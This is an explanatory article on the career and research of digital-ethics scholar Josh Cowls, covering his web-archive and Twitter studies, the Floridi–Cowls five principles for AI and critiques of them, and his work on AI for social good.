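# Josh Cowls: career and research in digital ethics

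## Education, posts and collaborators

Josh Cowls is a British researcher in digital ethics, the study of the moral problems that data, algorithms and digital technology raise and how to address them. His best-known work is a 2019 paper with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, which condensed many overlapping statements on the ethics of AI into five principles. He has also written on AI for social good (AI projects meant to benefit society) and on the power that states and large platforms hold over digital technology. He has spent most of his career at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), the University of Oxford department that studies the internet and society, and the Alan Turing Institute (the Turing), the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI, in London.

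The field's institutions were new when Cowls joined them. The Turing was founded in 2015 and added AI to its remit in 2017. In November 2016, Floridi and the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo published a paper on what data ethics is. *What is data ethics?* (2016), the Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the paper, describes data ethics as an emerging branch of research. The Turing had just held a workshop to decide what its own work on the subject should cover. Cowls had previously studied web archives and political communication.

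### Oxford and MIT

Cowls earned a BA from the University of Exeter in 2011. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's profile page *Josh Cowls*, he was an MSc student there from October 2012 to July 2013 and a research assistant from September 2013 to August 2015.

During that post he worked on the history of the British web. In *Mapping the UK Webspace* (2014), Hale, Yasseri and colleagues treated the archive as a single body of data, at a time when most people looked at archived webpages one by one through tools such as the Wayback Machine. They used about 30 terabytes of compressed material from .uk addresses, which the Internet Archive had gathered between 1996 and 2010 and the British Library had obtained as the basis of a national web archive. They kept only the links between different sites, so all of ox.ac.uk, for instance, counted as one point in a network. For each year they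 used the crawl that had captured the most links.

Commercial sites made up at least 85% of the four largest groups of British addresses in every year, but university and government sites received a disproportionate share of links. The researchers looked more closely at 121 universities, expecting prominent ones to attract more links and to link more to one another. The results only partly supported this. Membership of a university association did not help explain the network as a whole, although the 24 Russell Group universities, which include most of the country's elite institutions, linked heavily to one another. League-table position was a better predictor, and it improved over the decade. By 2010 the rank correlation between a university's place in the table and the number of links to it had reached 0.63.

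The clearest result was that connections between universities weakened with distance. For each pair of universities, the researchers divided the number of links from one to the other by the product of the total links leaving the first and the total arriving at the second. This kept large universities and those that link freely from dominating the results. The adjusted strength of a connection fell with distance *d* roughly as *d* to the power −0.28, so doubling the distance between two universities weakens the expected connection by about 18%. Hale and colleagues argued from this that geography still shapes academic relationships in the internet age.

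They also described the exponent as a close match for Pan, Kaski and Fortunato's earlier findings on academic citations and collaborations between cities worldwide. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the citation figure of 0.30 came from data that had not been adjusted for size, and an adjustment similar to the one used for hyperlinks had raised it to 0.77. When both are adjusted, distance seems to have mattered much less for hyperlinks than for citations. The paper also acknowledges that so many British universities lie in and around London, Oxford and Cambridge that this one dense region could account for part of the effect.

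Cowls is the third of six authors, all then at the OII, and the paper does not specify what each contributed. The group, again including Cowls, returned to the material in a book chapter, *Analysing the UK web domain and exploring 15 years of UK universities* (Meyer, Yasseri and colleagues, 2017).

Cowls wrote his next study alone. He began it in September 2015, and it became his thesis for the Comparative Media Studies programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which awarded him a Master of Science degree in June 2017. In the thesis, *From Trump Tower to the White House, in 140 Characters*, Cowls (2017) argued that Donald Trump's use of Twitter was a necessary but far from sufficient cause of his victory in the 2016 presidential election.

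The thesis centres on an idea he called "paranoid populism". He adopted a definition of populism as setting virtuous ordinary people against a self-serving elite, and combined it with a long American habit of political suspicion. He compared Trump with two earlier paranoid populists: Charles Coughlin, who reached millions by radio in the 1930s, and Pat Robertson, who built a devoted following through his own cable television network. Technological, legal and economic obstacles kept both men from achieving their larger political ambitions. Cowls argued that Twitter gave Trump an audience as broad as Coughlin's and as loyal as Robertson's, because he could address supporters directly while provoking the mainstream media into covering him.

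To test part of this, he counted the recurring words and phrases in the 3,429 tweets that Trump sent between announcing his candidacy and winning the Indiana primary in May 2016. "Make America Great Again" was the most common four-word phrase, with 133 uses. "I will be interviewed" came second, which Cowls took as a sign of how much the account steered followers towards television. The words "border" and "immigration" each appeared more often than "jobs", and "economy" appeared only seven times.

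After the primaries the pattern changed. Of Trump's 38 references to the *New York Times* account, 25 called the paper "failing". Cowls interpreted the shift using two ideas from communication research, agenda-setting and framing. Agenda-setting is the effect of the volume of coverage on what audiences think is important, and it matters most to a candidate in a crowded primary. Framing is the effect of how the coverage presents its subject. By the general election Trump had all the coverage he could want, so he turned to discrediting the outlets that portrayed him badly.

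This is a persuasive description of the campaign's messages, and retweets grew faster than Trump's following, which supports the claim that the messages spread widely. But calling Twitter necessary implies that Trump would have lost without it, and counts of tweets and retweets cannot establish that. Cowls recognised some of this difficulty. He pointed out that people also retweet from shock or outrage, and that Trump's 13 million followers on election day were equal to less than a tenth of the votes cast, so he still needed help from conventional media. Writing only months after the election, Cowls presented the study as an early attempt at an explanation that would take decades.

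### The Turing and its ethics bodies

Cowls returned to the OII as a research associate from July 2017 to November 2019. He also began work on data ethics at the Turing after graduation, according to the MIT Comparative Media Studies alumni page *Josh Cowls*. The OII's undated biography describes him as a research associate in data ethics at the Turing and a member of its public policy programme, helping government bodies put principles of digital ethics into practice. His Oxford DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD) was also linked to the Turing, in London, where he was a doctoral student. His stated research interest was democratic decision-making in the digital era.

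He belonged to two of the Turing's ethics bodies, which had different roles. The Data Ethics Group was to lead the Turing's research agenda in data ethics and advise the rest of the organisation on good practice. Floridi (2017), in *Luciano Floridi to Chair Alan Turing Institute Data Ethics Group*, announced its first members in January of that year: an economist, two legal scholars, a philosopher and a political scientist, with Floridi as chair. Cowls was still at MIT then and joined later.

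Cowls was convenor of the Ethics Advisory Group, which dealt with individual research projects. The UK Statistics Authority's *Annex A Landscape Review Table* (2021), a survey of data-ethics resources across public bodies, includes the group in its entry for the Turing. The *Turing Ethics Advisory Group practice application form* from Turing Data Stories, a project in which volunteers publish tutorials built on open data, gives a fair idea of what the group wanted to know. It begins with the project's purpose, data and methods, then covers consent, privacy, security and any other harm to individuals, society or the environment. At the end, applicants declare whether their safeguards are sufficient and whether they have told the reviewers enough to judge.

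This project fitted the form badly because many people would write its stories over time, and no single review could cover them all. The team instead asked the group to assess the team's own review procedure, in which authors would check a story against a set of ethical requirements when they proposed it, and other contributors would check it again just before publication. The form depends heavily on what researchers choose to disclose, and because this was a practice run, it shows the group's questions but none of its rulings.

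The Turing was already working towards continuous ethics review, according to a December 2022 report by Petermann, Tempini and colleagues for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute concerned with data and AI. Researchers usually went to an ethics committee once, after they had defined a project and applied for money. Under the new model, they would talk to reviewers from the design stage through to publication, since some problems cannot be foreseen at the start. The model would also need specialist staff and people with the authority to turn down a project that already had funding. The report lists Cowls in its acknowledgements among the workshop participants and interviewees, but does not attribute any particular proposal to him.

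The Alan Turing Institute later adopted a more formal procedure. Its *Turing Research Ethics (TREx) Policy* (2025) normally requires an ethics review, preferably before the research begins, for work that the institute carries out or supports with staff time or computing. A secretariat sorts applications by how much concern they are likely to raise, and the most serious cases can go to the chief executive.

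At the Turing, Cowls took part in a project with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, on how organisations should explain decisions that algorithms make or assist. The project produced the guidance *Explaining decisions made with AI* in 2020. A BMJ Research Forum biography lists David Leslie, a Turing ethicist, as one of its principal co-authors. Cowls's OII biography records only that he was involved in the framework, without specifying the stage.

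He also sat on the ethics committee of Machine Intelligence Garage, a programme for AI start-ups at Digital Catapult, a British agency that promotes new digital technology. Floridi chaired that committee too, according to Digital Catapult's *Luciano Floridi*. Cowls also helped establish the Ada Lovelace Institute, which the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, set up in 2018. The foundation also funded *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019), which proposed a research programme for the field, and Cowls was one of its reviewers.

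### The Digital Ethics Lab

Most of Cowls's publications after 2017 came out of the Digital Ethics Lab, which Floridi directed at the OII. Floridi was his most important collaborator. Cowls was rapporteur for AI4People, the European forum whose committee Floridi chaired, and the 2019 paper on the five principles grew out of that work. Taddeo wrote with both of them on AI for social good and many other topics.

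The other regular co-authors were Huw Roberts, Andreas Tsamados and Jessica Morley. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists Roberts first and Cowls second on two 2021 papers, about Chinese AI policy and European digital sovereignty. Tsamados and Cowls both contributed to a 2022 paper on reforming British data protection law. Floridi is the last author on all three, a position that many disciplines reserve for the senior researcher. In 2021 Cowls and Morley also wrote a paper with three colleagues, but without Floridi or Taddeo, on digital phenotyping, the use of data from phones and wearable devices to infer a person's health or behaviour.

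Cowls also co-edited *The 2020 Yearbook of the Digital Ethics Lab* with Morley, which Springer published in 2021. Both were doctoral researchers at the OII, according to the contributor note on The Portobello Bookshop's *Jessica Morley* page. Judging by its entry on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, the book included a chapter of ethical guidelines for digital Covid-19 contact tracing. Floridi left Oxford for Yale University in 2023 and founded its Digital Ethics Center, where Morley later joined him.

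*The ethics of algorithms: key problems and solutions*, published in *AI & Society*, is a good example of how the group worked. Tsamados led it, and his co-authors included Cowls, Morley, Roberts, Taddeo and Floridi. The paper is a review that updates a six-part map of the debate from 2016, which Floridi and Taddeo had helped draw up, with newer research and proposed remedies.

- **Inconclusive evidence.** Algorithms that learn from data find correlations, which may not justify acting against a particular person.
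- **Inscrutable evidence.** Nobody affected by a decision, and sometimes nobody at all, can see how the data led to it.
- **Misguided evidence.** A conclusion is only as sound as the data behind it, so skewed data produce biased results.
- **Unfair outcomes.** A decision can rest on good evidence and still discriminate against a group.
- **Transformative effects.** Systems that profile people and filter what they see can erode their autonomy and privacy.
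- **Traceability.** When many people and components contribute to a harm, it is hard to establish who is morally responsible.

The scheme separates faults in the information an algorithm relies on from faults in its effects, because they need different remedies. Better data may correct a biased result, but it will not help where an accurate prediction leads to unfair treatment. The paper has seven authors and uses a framework taken from earlier work, so it offers little basis for judging what Cowls contributed.

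### The DPhil and after

Cowls was a DPhil student at the OII from October 2018 to July 2023. The institute's profile does not mention a degree for this period, so it is unclear whether he completed the doctorate. The heading above his name reads "Former MSc Student", which could mean that he left without the doctorate or that nobody updated the page. July 2023 is also the last date in the record of his posts.

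## AI4People and the five principles for AI

Cowls was working on the five principles before he began his doctorate. He was first author of *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework* (Cowls and Floridi, 2018), a 14-page working paper from June 2018. It describes four opportunities that AI offers society, four risks of overusing or misusing it, the benefits lost by underusing it, and five principles to guide its development. The abstract does not name the principles, but the keywords include bioethics, autonomy and justice, which all belong to the later framework.

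The report *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) followed in November. It kept the plan of the working paper and added 20 recommendations for Europe. As rapporteur, Cowls was responsible for writing up the work of the forum's committee of 12 experts. For details of how existing sets of principles had been compared, the report cited a forthcoming paper by Cowls and Floridi, again with Cowls named first. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) gave a full account of the method, but with Floridi named first. The order of names is poor evidence of who did what, but the working paper suggests that Cowls helped to design the framework as well as recording the committee's discussions.

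### Opportunities, risks and recommendations

The report pairs each opportunity with a risk that comes from overusing AI by accident or misusing it on purpose.

| Opportunity | Matching risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-realisation: people have more freedom to develop their abilities and interests | Devaluing human abilities | Automating dull work frees time, as the washing machine did, but doctors or pilots who lose their skills cannot step in when a system fails |
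| Human agency: people can do more, better and faster | Removing human responsibility | AI can support decisions on parole or credit, but people may treat it as a black box beyond anyone's control |
| Societal capabilities: societies can achieve more together | Reducing human control | AI can improve medicine and transport, but people may hand over decisions that they ought to supervise |
| Societal cohesion: people can coordinate on global problems | Eroding self-determination | A society could choose a system that nudges it to cut emissions, but constant nudging may also change behaviour in ways nobody chose |

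Floridi and his co-authors also worried that societies would use AI too little. Fear or ignorance could lead to clumsy regulation, low investment or a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops, and people would miss out on real benefits. The report therefore presents ethics as a way to get more out of AI as well as a restraint on it. Floridi and his colleagues argued that obeying the law is only the minimum, and that an organisation that also considers ethics can find uses the public will welcome and avoid legal ones it will reject.

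The recommendations fall into four groups. Three cover what to assess, such as which tasks society should not delegate to AI. Eight cover what to develop, including an EU agency that would evaluate AI products and monitor them after release, as regulators do with medicines. Six are financial incentives, for example to create deregulated zones where developers could lawfully test AI systems. The last three are forms of support, such as helping company boards take responsibility for their companies' AI, possibly through an ethics committee with the power to audit.

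### How 47 principles became five

By 2018 so many organisations had issued principles for AI that most of the lists were redundant if they were alike, and would confuse anyone trying to follow them if they differed. Floridi and Cowls thought the worst outcome would be a "market for principles", in which companies and others could shop for the set that suited them.

They compared six documents. Each had to be from the previous three years and come from a reputable organisation with many kinds of stakeholder and at least national scope. It also had to address the effect of AI on society as a whole, which ruled out guidelines for a single industry. They did not report how many other documents they had considered.

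| Document | Origin | How many of the five principles it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | A conference that the Future of Life Institute organised | Five |
| Montreal Declaration (2017) | University of Montreal | Five |
| Ethically Aligned Design, version 2 (2017) | IEEE, a professional body for engineers | Three (not autonomy or justice) |
| Statement on AI, robotics and "autonomous" systems (2018) | European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission | Five |
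| AI in the UK (2018) | House of Lords committee on AI | Five |
| Tenets (2018) | Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and civil society groups | Four (not autonomy) |

Floridi and Cowls counted 47 principles in these documents, after leaving some out. They dropped five of the 23 Asilomar principles, which were about research, because they concerned the practicalities of developing AI. The remaining 18 make up 38% of the total. They kept three of the Partnership's eight tenets and left out those that were aims for the organisation itself. Five more principles came from the House of Lords committee, so the other three documents must account for the remaining 21.

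Next, Floridi and Cowls compared the 47 principles with the four that dominate bioethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. They chose bioethics because, like AI ethics, it deals with new kinds of agents, patients and environments. The four fitted well, but documents throughout the set also demanded that people be able to understand AI systems and hold someone to account for them, and none of the four clearly covered this. They made it the fifth principle, explicability. They reported that the five cover all 47, but they published the matches only document by document, so readers cannot check which of the five each of the 47 was matched to.

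### What each principle requires

*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Adams, 2023) describes a doctor who has to decide which patients with pneumonia to admit, with help from a machine-learning model that predicts each patient's risk of death. The model has learned that patients with asthma are at lower risk, because they died less often in its training data. They died less often only because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. Adams uses the case, which he adapted from a real model, to discuss explicability, but the other four principles also apply to it.

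Beneficence requires AI to promote the well-being of people and the planet. For example, if a model predicted risk better than a doctor, it would help a hospital give its beds to the patients who most need them.

Non-maleficence requires people to prevent both accidental and deliberate harm. Here the model would send home asthma patients who are in danger, even if it improved care on average. The principle also covers privacy, so the hospital would have to protect the records it feeds into the model.

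Non-maleficence also covers some of the main concerns of AI safety. The Asilomar Principles warn about an AI arms race and about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable. They also urge caution about assuming any upper limit on what future AI can do. Floridi and Cowls therefore put some potentially catastrophic dangers in the same category as a breach of medical privacy. The framework does not rank harms by severity, so it offers little help in deciding which to tackle first.

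Autonomy concerns the power to decide. People give up some of that power whenever they use AI, but Floridi and Cowls argued that people should still choose which decisions to delegate and be able to take any of them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. In a hospital, for example, the doctor must be free to overrule the model, and the hospital must be able to stop using it. This is also a safety requirement, because it limits the autonomy of machines to protect that of people. The framework leaves open the technical problem of how to keep a highly capable system under that kind of control.

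The meanings of justice in the six documents include correcting past discrimination, sharing the benefits of AI and protecting social arrangements such as health insurance. The pneumonia model would violate any standard that forbids systematic neglect of one group of patients, and a less visible flaw could lead to similar neglect of women or ethnic minorities.

Explicability combines intelligibility (how the system works) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works). Doctors who could see that asthma was lowering the risk score would soon suspect a mistake. The hospital would also need to establish whether the developers, its managers or the doctors should be held responsible for the results. Floridi and Cowls regarded explicability as a condition for meeting the other principles. The case supports this view, because nobody can tell that the model is harmful or unjust until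 someone understands what it is doing.

### How much the documents agree

Floridi and Cowls found the overlap between the six documents "impressive and reassuring". The overlap is weaker evidence of agreement than it first appears, because the categories are so broad. Justice, for example, covers both unbiased data and social insurance, so it will fit most lists of principles even if their writers agree on nothing specific.

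Explicability owes even more to how Floridi and Cowls grouped the material. The documents raise both transparency and accountability, but treating them as one principle was largely their own decision. The terms they quoted from the House of Lords committee and the Partnership on AI concern only whether people can understand a system. They quoted separate terms for transparency and accountability only from the IEEE document, and they quoted nothing on either issue from the Montreal Declaration.

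A larger survey from the same year (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) covered 84 sets of guidelines, including all six of these documents, and sorted their contents under 11 headings. No principle appeared in all 84. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Beneficence appeared in 41 and freedom and autonomy in 34, so two of the five principles were each missing from more than half of the guidelines.

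The gap comes partly from the choice of documents. Companies issued 19 of the 84, and the requirement for a multi-stakeholder organisation would have excluded a company's own principles. It also comes partly from the counting, since Jobin and her co-authors gave privacy its own heading and separated transparency from responsibility. These differences in method less easily explain the disagreements they found about what the principles meant. The guidelines differed on whether AI should benefit customers, everyone, humanity or all sentient creatures, and on whether developers, institutions or whole industries should be responsible for it. Some of the remedies also conflicted, since collecting more data can reduce bias but can also weaken people's control over their personal information.

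The survey is not a fully independent check. Effy Vayena, one of its authors, had also co-written the AI4People report. The survey's 84 documents include that report and a framework from the Machine Intelligence Garage ethics committee, on which Floridi and Cowls both sat. The survey found no guidelines from individual countries in Africa or South America.

Floridi and Cowls acknowledged much of this. They noted that the documents often use similar terms to mean different things, and that all six came from global initiatives or Western liberal democracies. They wanted a wider range of perspectives, especially from China, and rejected the idea that ethics could be a European speciality. Cowls was pursuing the question in a then-unpublished paper with two other colleagues on geographic representation in algorithmic ethics. In *From What to How* (2019), Morley, Floridi and colleagues soon added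 the Beijing AI Principles to the comparison, but still called the consensus fragile because the lists had gaps and their terms might not mean the same thing. The evidence suggests broad agreement on the subjects that AI ethics should cover, but much less on what to do about them.

### The dispute over explicability

The new principle drew the most direct criticism. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argued that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. Similarly, he sees no need for an AI system to explain its moves in the board game Go.

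A general requirement could also block useful systems. Robbins's example is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. Because it only alerts the operator, he thought its reasons did not matter as long as it was accurate. He admitted that operators might come to depend on it and miss cases they would once have caught.

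Robbins's most ambitious objection is a catch-22. Suppose a bank rejects a loan application based on a model whose output includes the reasons for the decision. Someone must then judge whether those reasons are acceptable, which requires knowing what a good reason would be. But if the bank already knows that, Robbins argued, it can write the rules into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning.

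The AI4People report partly answers the first two objections, because it recommends explanations only for AI systems that make "socially significant decisions". Robbins doubted that anyone meant to require explanations from all AI, but he argued that once people specify which decisions need explaining, the principle is no longer about AI. His point about where the duty belongs is reasonable, though it would make little difference to a bank or hospital that has to meet that duty.

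The catch-22 is less convincing. People can often recognise a bad reason without being able to write down a complete set of good ones. A doctor would see that asthma should not count in a pneumonia patient's favour, but might not be able to write a program that predicts deaths as well as the model does. Robbins himself accepted that explanations can reveal factors nobody had thought of, which researchers could then test. His argument also concerns only intelligibility, and someone still has to answer for a system's results when its reasons are obscure.

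Other critics have disagreed about how many principles there should be. Adams reports that some think the original four already require doctors to explain their decisions, so a fifth is unnecessary. Others would replace explicability with separate principles of control, transparency and accountability. Adams defends the five, arguing that the principles of bioethics have always linked general moral theory to practical decisions, and that explicability can do this even though its purpose is to serve the other four.

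Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, considers the moral status and purpose of explicability still unsettled, and proposes treating it as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a stronger duty outweighs it. On this account, explanations give the people affected by a decision good grounds for trust and help decision-makers keep their autonomy. Buijsman (2026) discusses the reasons for requiring explanations from AI in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, published in *Minds and Machines*, as were the AI4People report and Robbins's criticism. *Ethical-legal implications of AI-powered healthcare in critical perspective* uses the framework in health law, applying the four bioethics principles to medical AI and adding explicability, which it defines very similarly to Floridi and Cowls.

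### From principles to practice

Other critics accept the principles but doubt that they will change much. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) questioned the comparison with medicine on which Floridi and Cowls's framework depends. Like them, he worked at both the OII and the Turing.

Doctors share the aim of patient health and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first, while developers in private companies owe their main duties to shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history, and it revised its standards after abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Its ethics committees and professional boards turn general principles into rules for particular cases. A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, but a software engineer expelled from a professional body can usually keep working.

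Mittelstadt supported this with research on codes of ethics. One study found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis found that codes reduce unethical behaviour only when organisations enforce them and make them part of their culture. He also argued that words such as "fairness" hide serious political disagreements, which become clear only when someone has to apply the words.

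This is a strong objection to any claim that principles are enough, but Floridi and Cowls did not claim that; they described the framework as a basis for laws, technical standards and good practice. The AI4People report had already recommended several of the things Mittelstadt found missing, including professional codes with certification and a way for people to get redress. Cowls's later work on seven factors for AI for social good was another attempt to make the principles practical. But none of the framework's three versions includes a method for resolving conflicts between principles, which Mittelstadt regarded as the real work of AI ethics.

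Floridi and Cowls had tried to reduce the excess of AI principles, but the gap between principles and practice did not close quickly. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) offered several explanations, including confusion over who was responsible, poor communication between engineers and social scientists, and too many tools. Morley and her co-authors had catalogued 106 tools and methods for responsible AI, few of which anyone had tested thoroughly.

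Mittelstadt wrote that the approach could still count as a success if AI ethics produced a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users. The AI4People framework's effect on official policy is therefore important.

### Influence on the EU and the OECD

Floridi and Cowls wrote that the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had largely adopted their framework. They added that the group's guidelines had influenced the AI recommendation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which reached 42 countries.

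The European part of the claim is credible. According to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018), the expert group presented its draft on 18 December 2018, about three weeks after the AI4People report came out, and received more than 500 comments. The final version of April 2019 has four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. "Explicability" is an unusual word, so its appearance this soon after the report is unlikely to be a coincidence. Adams also credits the group with adopting the expanded set of principles.

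But Floridi was a member of the expert group, as the 2019 paper discloses, so he did not have to persuade it as an outsider. The final guidelines also have no separate principle of beneficence, although Floridi and Cowls's table shows the group as including all five principles. Besides principles, the guidelines contain seven requirements for trustworthy AI and an assessment list for checking them, according to era.gv.at's *AI Ethics Guidelines*, an Austrian government summary.

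The evidence for influence on the OECD is weaker. Its recommendation does not use the combined idea of explicability, and the comparison by Morley and colleagues lists "transparency and explainability" and "accountability" as separate OECD principles. Many earlier guidelines contained both ideas, and Floridi and Cowls offered no evidence that the OECD had taken them from the expert group. The 42 countries adopted the OECD's own text, which is not the same as endorsing the five principles. The same table also includes the AI4People report as a recent document that contains all five, but this adds no support because Floridi and Cowls had helped to write that report.

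The paper's acknowledgements list Facebook, Google and a British research hub on connected devices that received public money among the funders of Floridi's work. Cowls declared only his doctoral studentship from the Turing. The company funding matters because both Mittelstadt and Jobin's team discussed the suspicion that industry promotes ethical principles to avoid regulation. The AI4People committee also included people from IBM, the technology company Naver and the trade association Digital Europe. Its report warned against heavy-handed rules, but it also called for a new EU oversight agency and compulsory liability insurance for some kinds of AI, neither of which would help a company avoid regulation.

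## Research on AI for social good

The five principles apply to all AI, but the later work of Cowls and his colleagues concentrated on projects that aim to do good, such as software that predicts septic shock or helps prevent poaching. In *How to Design AI for Social Good*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2020) argued that designers did not understand what made these projects succeed, which led to avoidable failures and missed opportunities. In one avoidable failure, IBM's cancer software, trained on synthetic data and American medical protocols, suggested wrong treatments and lost doctors' trust. Another version of the same technology, built to identify biological mechanisms, also helped engineering students solve design problems, but this was a missed opportunity because the success was accidental and nobody could repeat it systematically.

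### The seven factors

Between October 2018 and May 2019, the researchers searched five academic databases for examples of AI for social good. A general search produced many results, so they searched again by area, such as healthcare, education or climate change, combining each area with terms for AI and the phrase "social good". They selected 27 clear cases of success or failure, then chose the seven they thought most representative.

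These cases illustrate the factors but do not test them, because Floridi and his co-authors chose the final seven partly for their potential to support the factors. Their search also depended on the phrase "social good", although they acknowledged that many beneficial projects do not use that term.

| Factor | What it means | What designers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability and incremental deployment | Tests must be able to reveal that a system fails a critical requirement, such as safety | Identify requirements that a test could show to be unmet, and test them in stages from the laboratory to the outside world |
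| Safeguards against the manipulation of predictors | People may change what a model measures without changing the real problem, and the model may rely on signs that do not cause the problem | Keep non-causal signs from distorting decisions and, where appropriate, limit knowledge of how inputs affect results |
| Receiver-contextualised intervention | Advice and interruptions should suit the people who receive them and leave them free to refuse | Consult users and others affected, and let users ignore or modify the advice |
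| Receiver-contextualised explanation and transparent purposes | People should get an explanation that suits them and be able to find out what the system is for | Choose concepts and a level of detail that fit the audience, and make the system's goal knowable by default |
| Privacy protection and data subject consent | People should have a say in how others use their personal data | Respect the level of consent that applies to each dataset |
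| Situational fairness | Characteristics such as gender should not affect a result when they are irrelevant, but should count when they matter | Remove irrelevant variables and their proxies, unless inclusion, safety or another ethical reason requires them |
| Human-friendly semanticisation | People should keep the power to decide what things mean | Avoid hindering people's ability to give meaning to things and make sense of them |

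Floridi and his colleagues illustrated the last factor, which is the most abstract, with software that predicts from past cases what courts will count as a "violation". Lawyers can use the software to forecast rulings, but if courts used it to define the word, judges could no longer develop the law.

The wildlife case shows the kind of mistake the first and third factors are meant to prevent. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) suggests patrol routes to officers using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people do. Its developers assumed the ground was fairly flat and had no serious obstacles, so the software used a wrong definition of the best route. More simulation might not have exposed the mistake, because the same routes would have looked good in any simulation that also assumed flat ground.

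Under the first factor, developers must state such an assumption in a form that a test could disprove, then test it somewhere safe. They may widen the trial only while the assumption holds, and must be ready to stop if something goes wrong. They therefore cannot go straight from a successful simulation to general use. Incremental testing of PAWS disproved the assumption, and the developers improved the routes. This approach cannot guarantee safety, because nobody can test a system in every possible situation. As Floridi and colleagues pointed out, tests can show that a system is untrustworthy but never that it is trustworthy.

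PAWS also failed on the third factor. Officers who met an obstacle could not request another route and had to stop using the software to find a way round it. The researchers contrasted this with a reminder system for people with cognitive disabilities. Its users could decline a prompt and receive it again later, and the software learned from their responses when to interrupt them.

The fourth factor is harder to apply. One project used AI to choose which homeless young people to educate about HIV, so that they would spread the information as widely as possible. The system calculated the expected benefit of each choice, but its developers thought shelter staff might misunderstand these calculations or find them irrelevant. When the developers showed staff the network of friendships instead, staff assumed that the best-connected people were the right choice, although a less well-connected group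 was often better. The developers then considered leaving out the calculations and justifying each choice in terms familiar to staff.

Floridi and his co-authors considered this a good example of fitting an explanation to its audience. But an explanation that omits the real basis of a decision can increase trust without helping anyone notice a mistake.

The factors can also conflict. If teachers know that a model uses maths grades to identify students at risk, they can inflate the grades, so following the second factor may require secrecy, while following the fourth requires openness. The paper does not rank the factors or give a method for settling conflicts between them. According to the paper, designers should consider all seven practices in advance and depart from one only for a clear and morally defensible reason, but it does not specify who should judge the reason. This guidance is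 still more practical than the five principles.

### A definition and a database

The 2020 paper called it needlessly reductive to divide projects into those that are for social good and those that are not. Cowls was first author of the next paper, written with Tsamados, Taddeo and Floridi and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2021. This time the team had to make that division to build a database of projects. Their three-clause definition of AI for social good (AI4SG) covers the design, development and deployment of AI systems.

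1. The system helps to prevent, reduce or resolve problems that harm human life or the natural world.
2. It makes possible developments that are socially preferable or environmentally sustainable. This allows for projects that improve on an acceptable situation as well as those that repair a bad one.
3. It does not introduce new forms of harm or make existing disparities and inequities worse.

A project must satisfy the third clause and at least one of the first two. The 2020 definition had only the first two clauses, so a project could meet it while creating new problems. Read literally, the third clause would exclude almost every project, since all computing uses energy and few tools help everyone equally. In practice, the team accepted projects with "no or minimal evidence" of negative side effects.

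Terms such as "socially preferable" are too vague to guide anyone without a standard to measure against, so the team used the 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which the United Nations General Assembly set in 2015. They argued that the goals have clear boundaries and depend less on the values of any one culture, because countries agreed on them internationally. Researchers already have ways to measure progress towards the goals and their 169 targets. A shared list can also reveal links between projects in different fields and show funders which problems receive too little attention. The team accepted that many good uses of AI fall outside the goals.

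One objection is that the SDGs are a political compromise. Governments negotiated them, so they show where many states' interests overlap, which may not be the same as what is good. A goal as broad as "peace, justice and strong institutions" can also cover policies that contradict each other. Cowls and his co-authors anticipated this objection, arguing that the goals are the closest thing available to a consensus of humanity. That is a reasonable defence of using the SDGs to compare projects across countries, but it does not establish what social good is.

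In *The AI gambit* (2021), a paper on climate change, Cowls, Tsamados and colleagues later raised a practical doubt about the targets and indicators, which mostly concern high-level policy. One climate indicator, for example, counts the countries that have strategies for reducing disaster risk, and it is hard to say what a single AI project contributes to that number.

The survey ran from July 2018 to November 2020. The researchers searched in English, Spanish and French through academic databases, government press releases, patent filings and existing collections of projects. Each project had to address at least one goal, use actual AI, have been in use for at least six months and have documented evidence of a positive impact. The researchers left out projects that companies ran alone with entirely proprietary systems. They found 108 projects that qualified.

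Every UN Sustainable Development Goal had at least one project. Health had the most, and climate action came fourth with 28. Gender equality, peace and justice, and partnerships for the goals each had fewer than five. The projects came from five continents, and 25 were from South America. However, only four of the climate projects were in the Global South, in Argentina, Peru and Chile.

The team thought the imbalance between goals probably reflected how well AI suits each problem. The distribution of clean water or energy is easier to express in a form a computer can use than gender equality is, and more ready-made tools exist for health. This is plausible, but the selection rules may have had a similar effect, because a hospital can often document results more easily than a campaign for women's rights can. The search methods probably also affected the geographical distribution of projects.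 One source was a database from the Inter-American Development Bank, which would have raised the South American total, while a project that appeared only in Chinese or Arabic was unlikely to be found.

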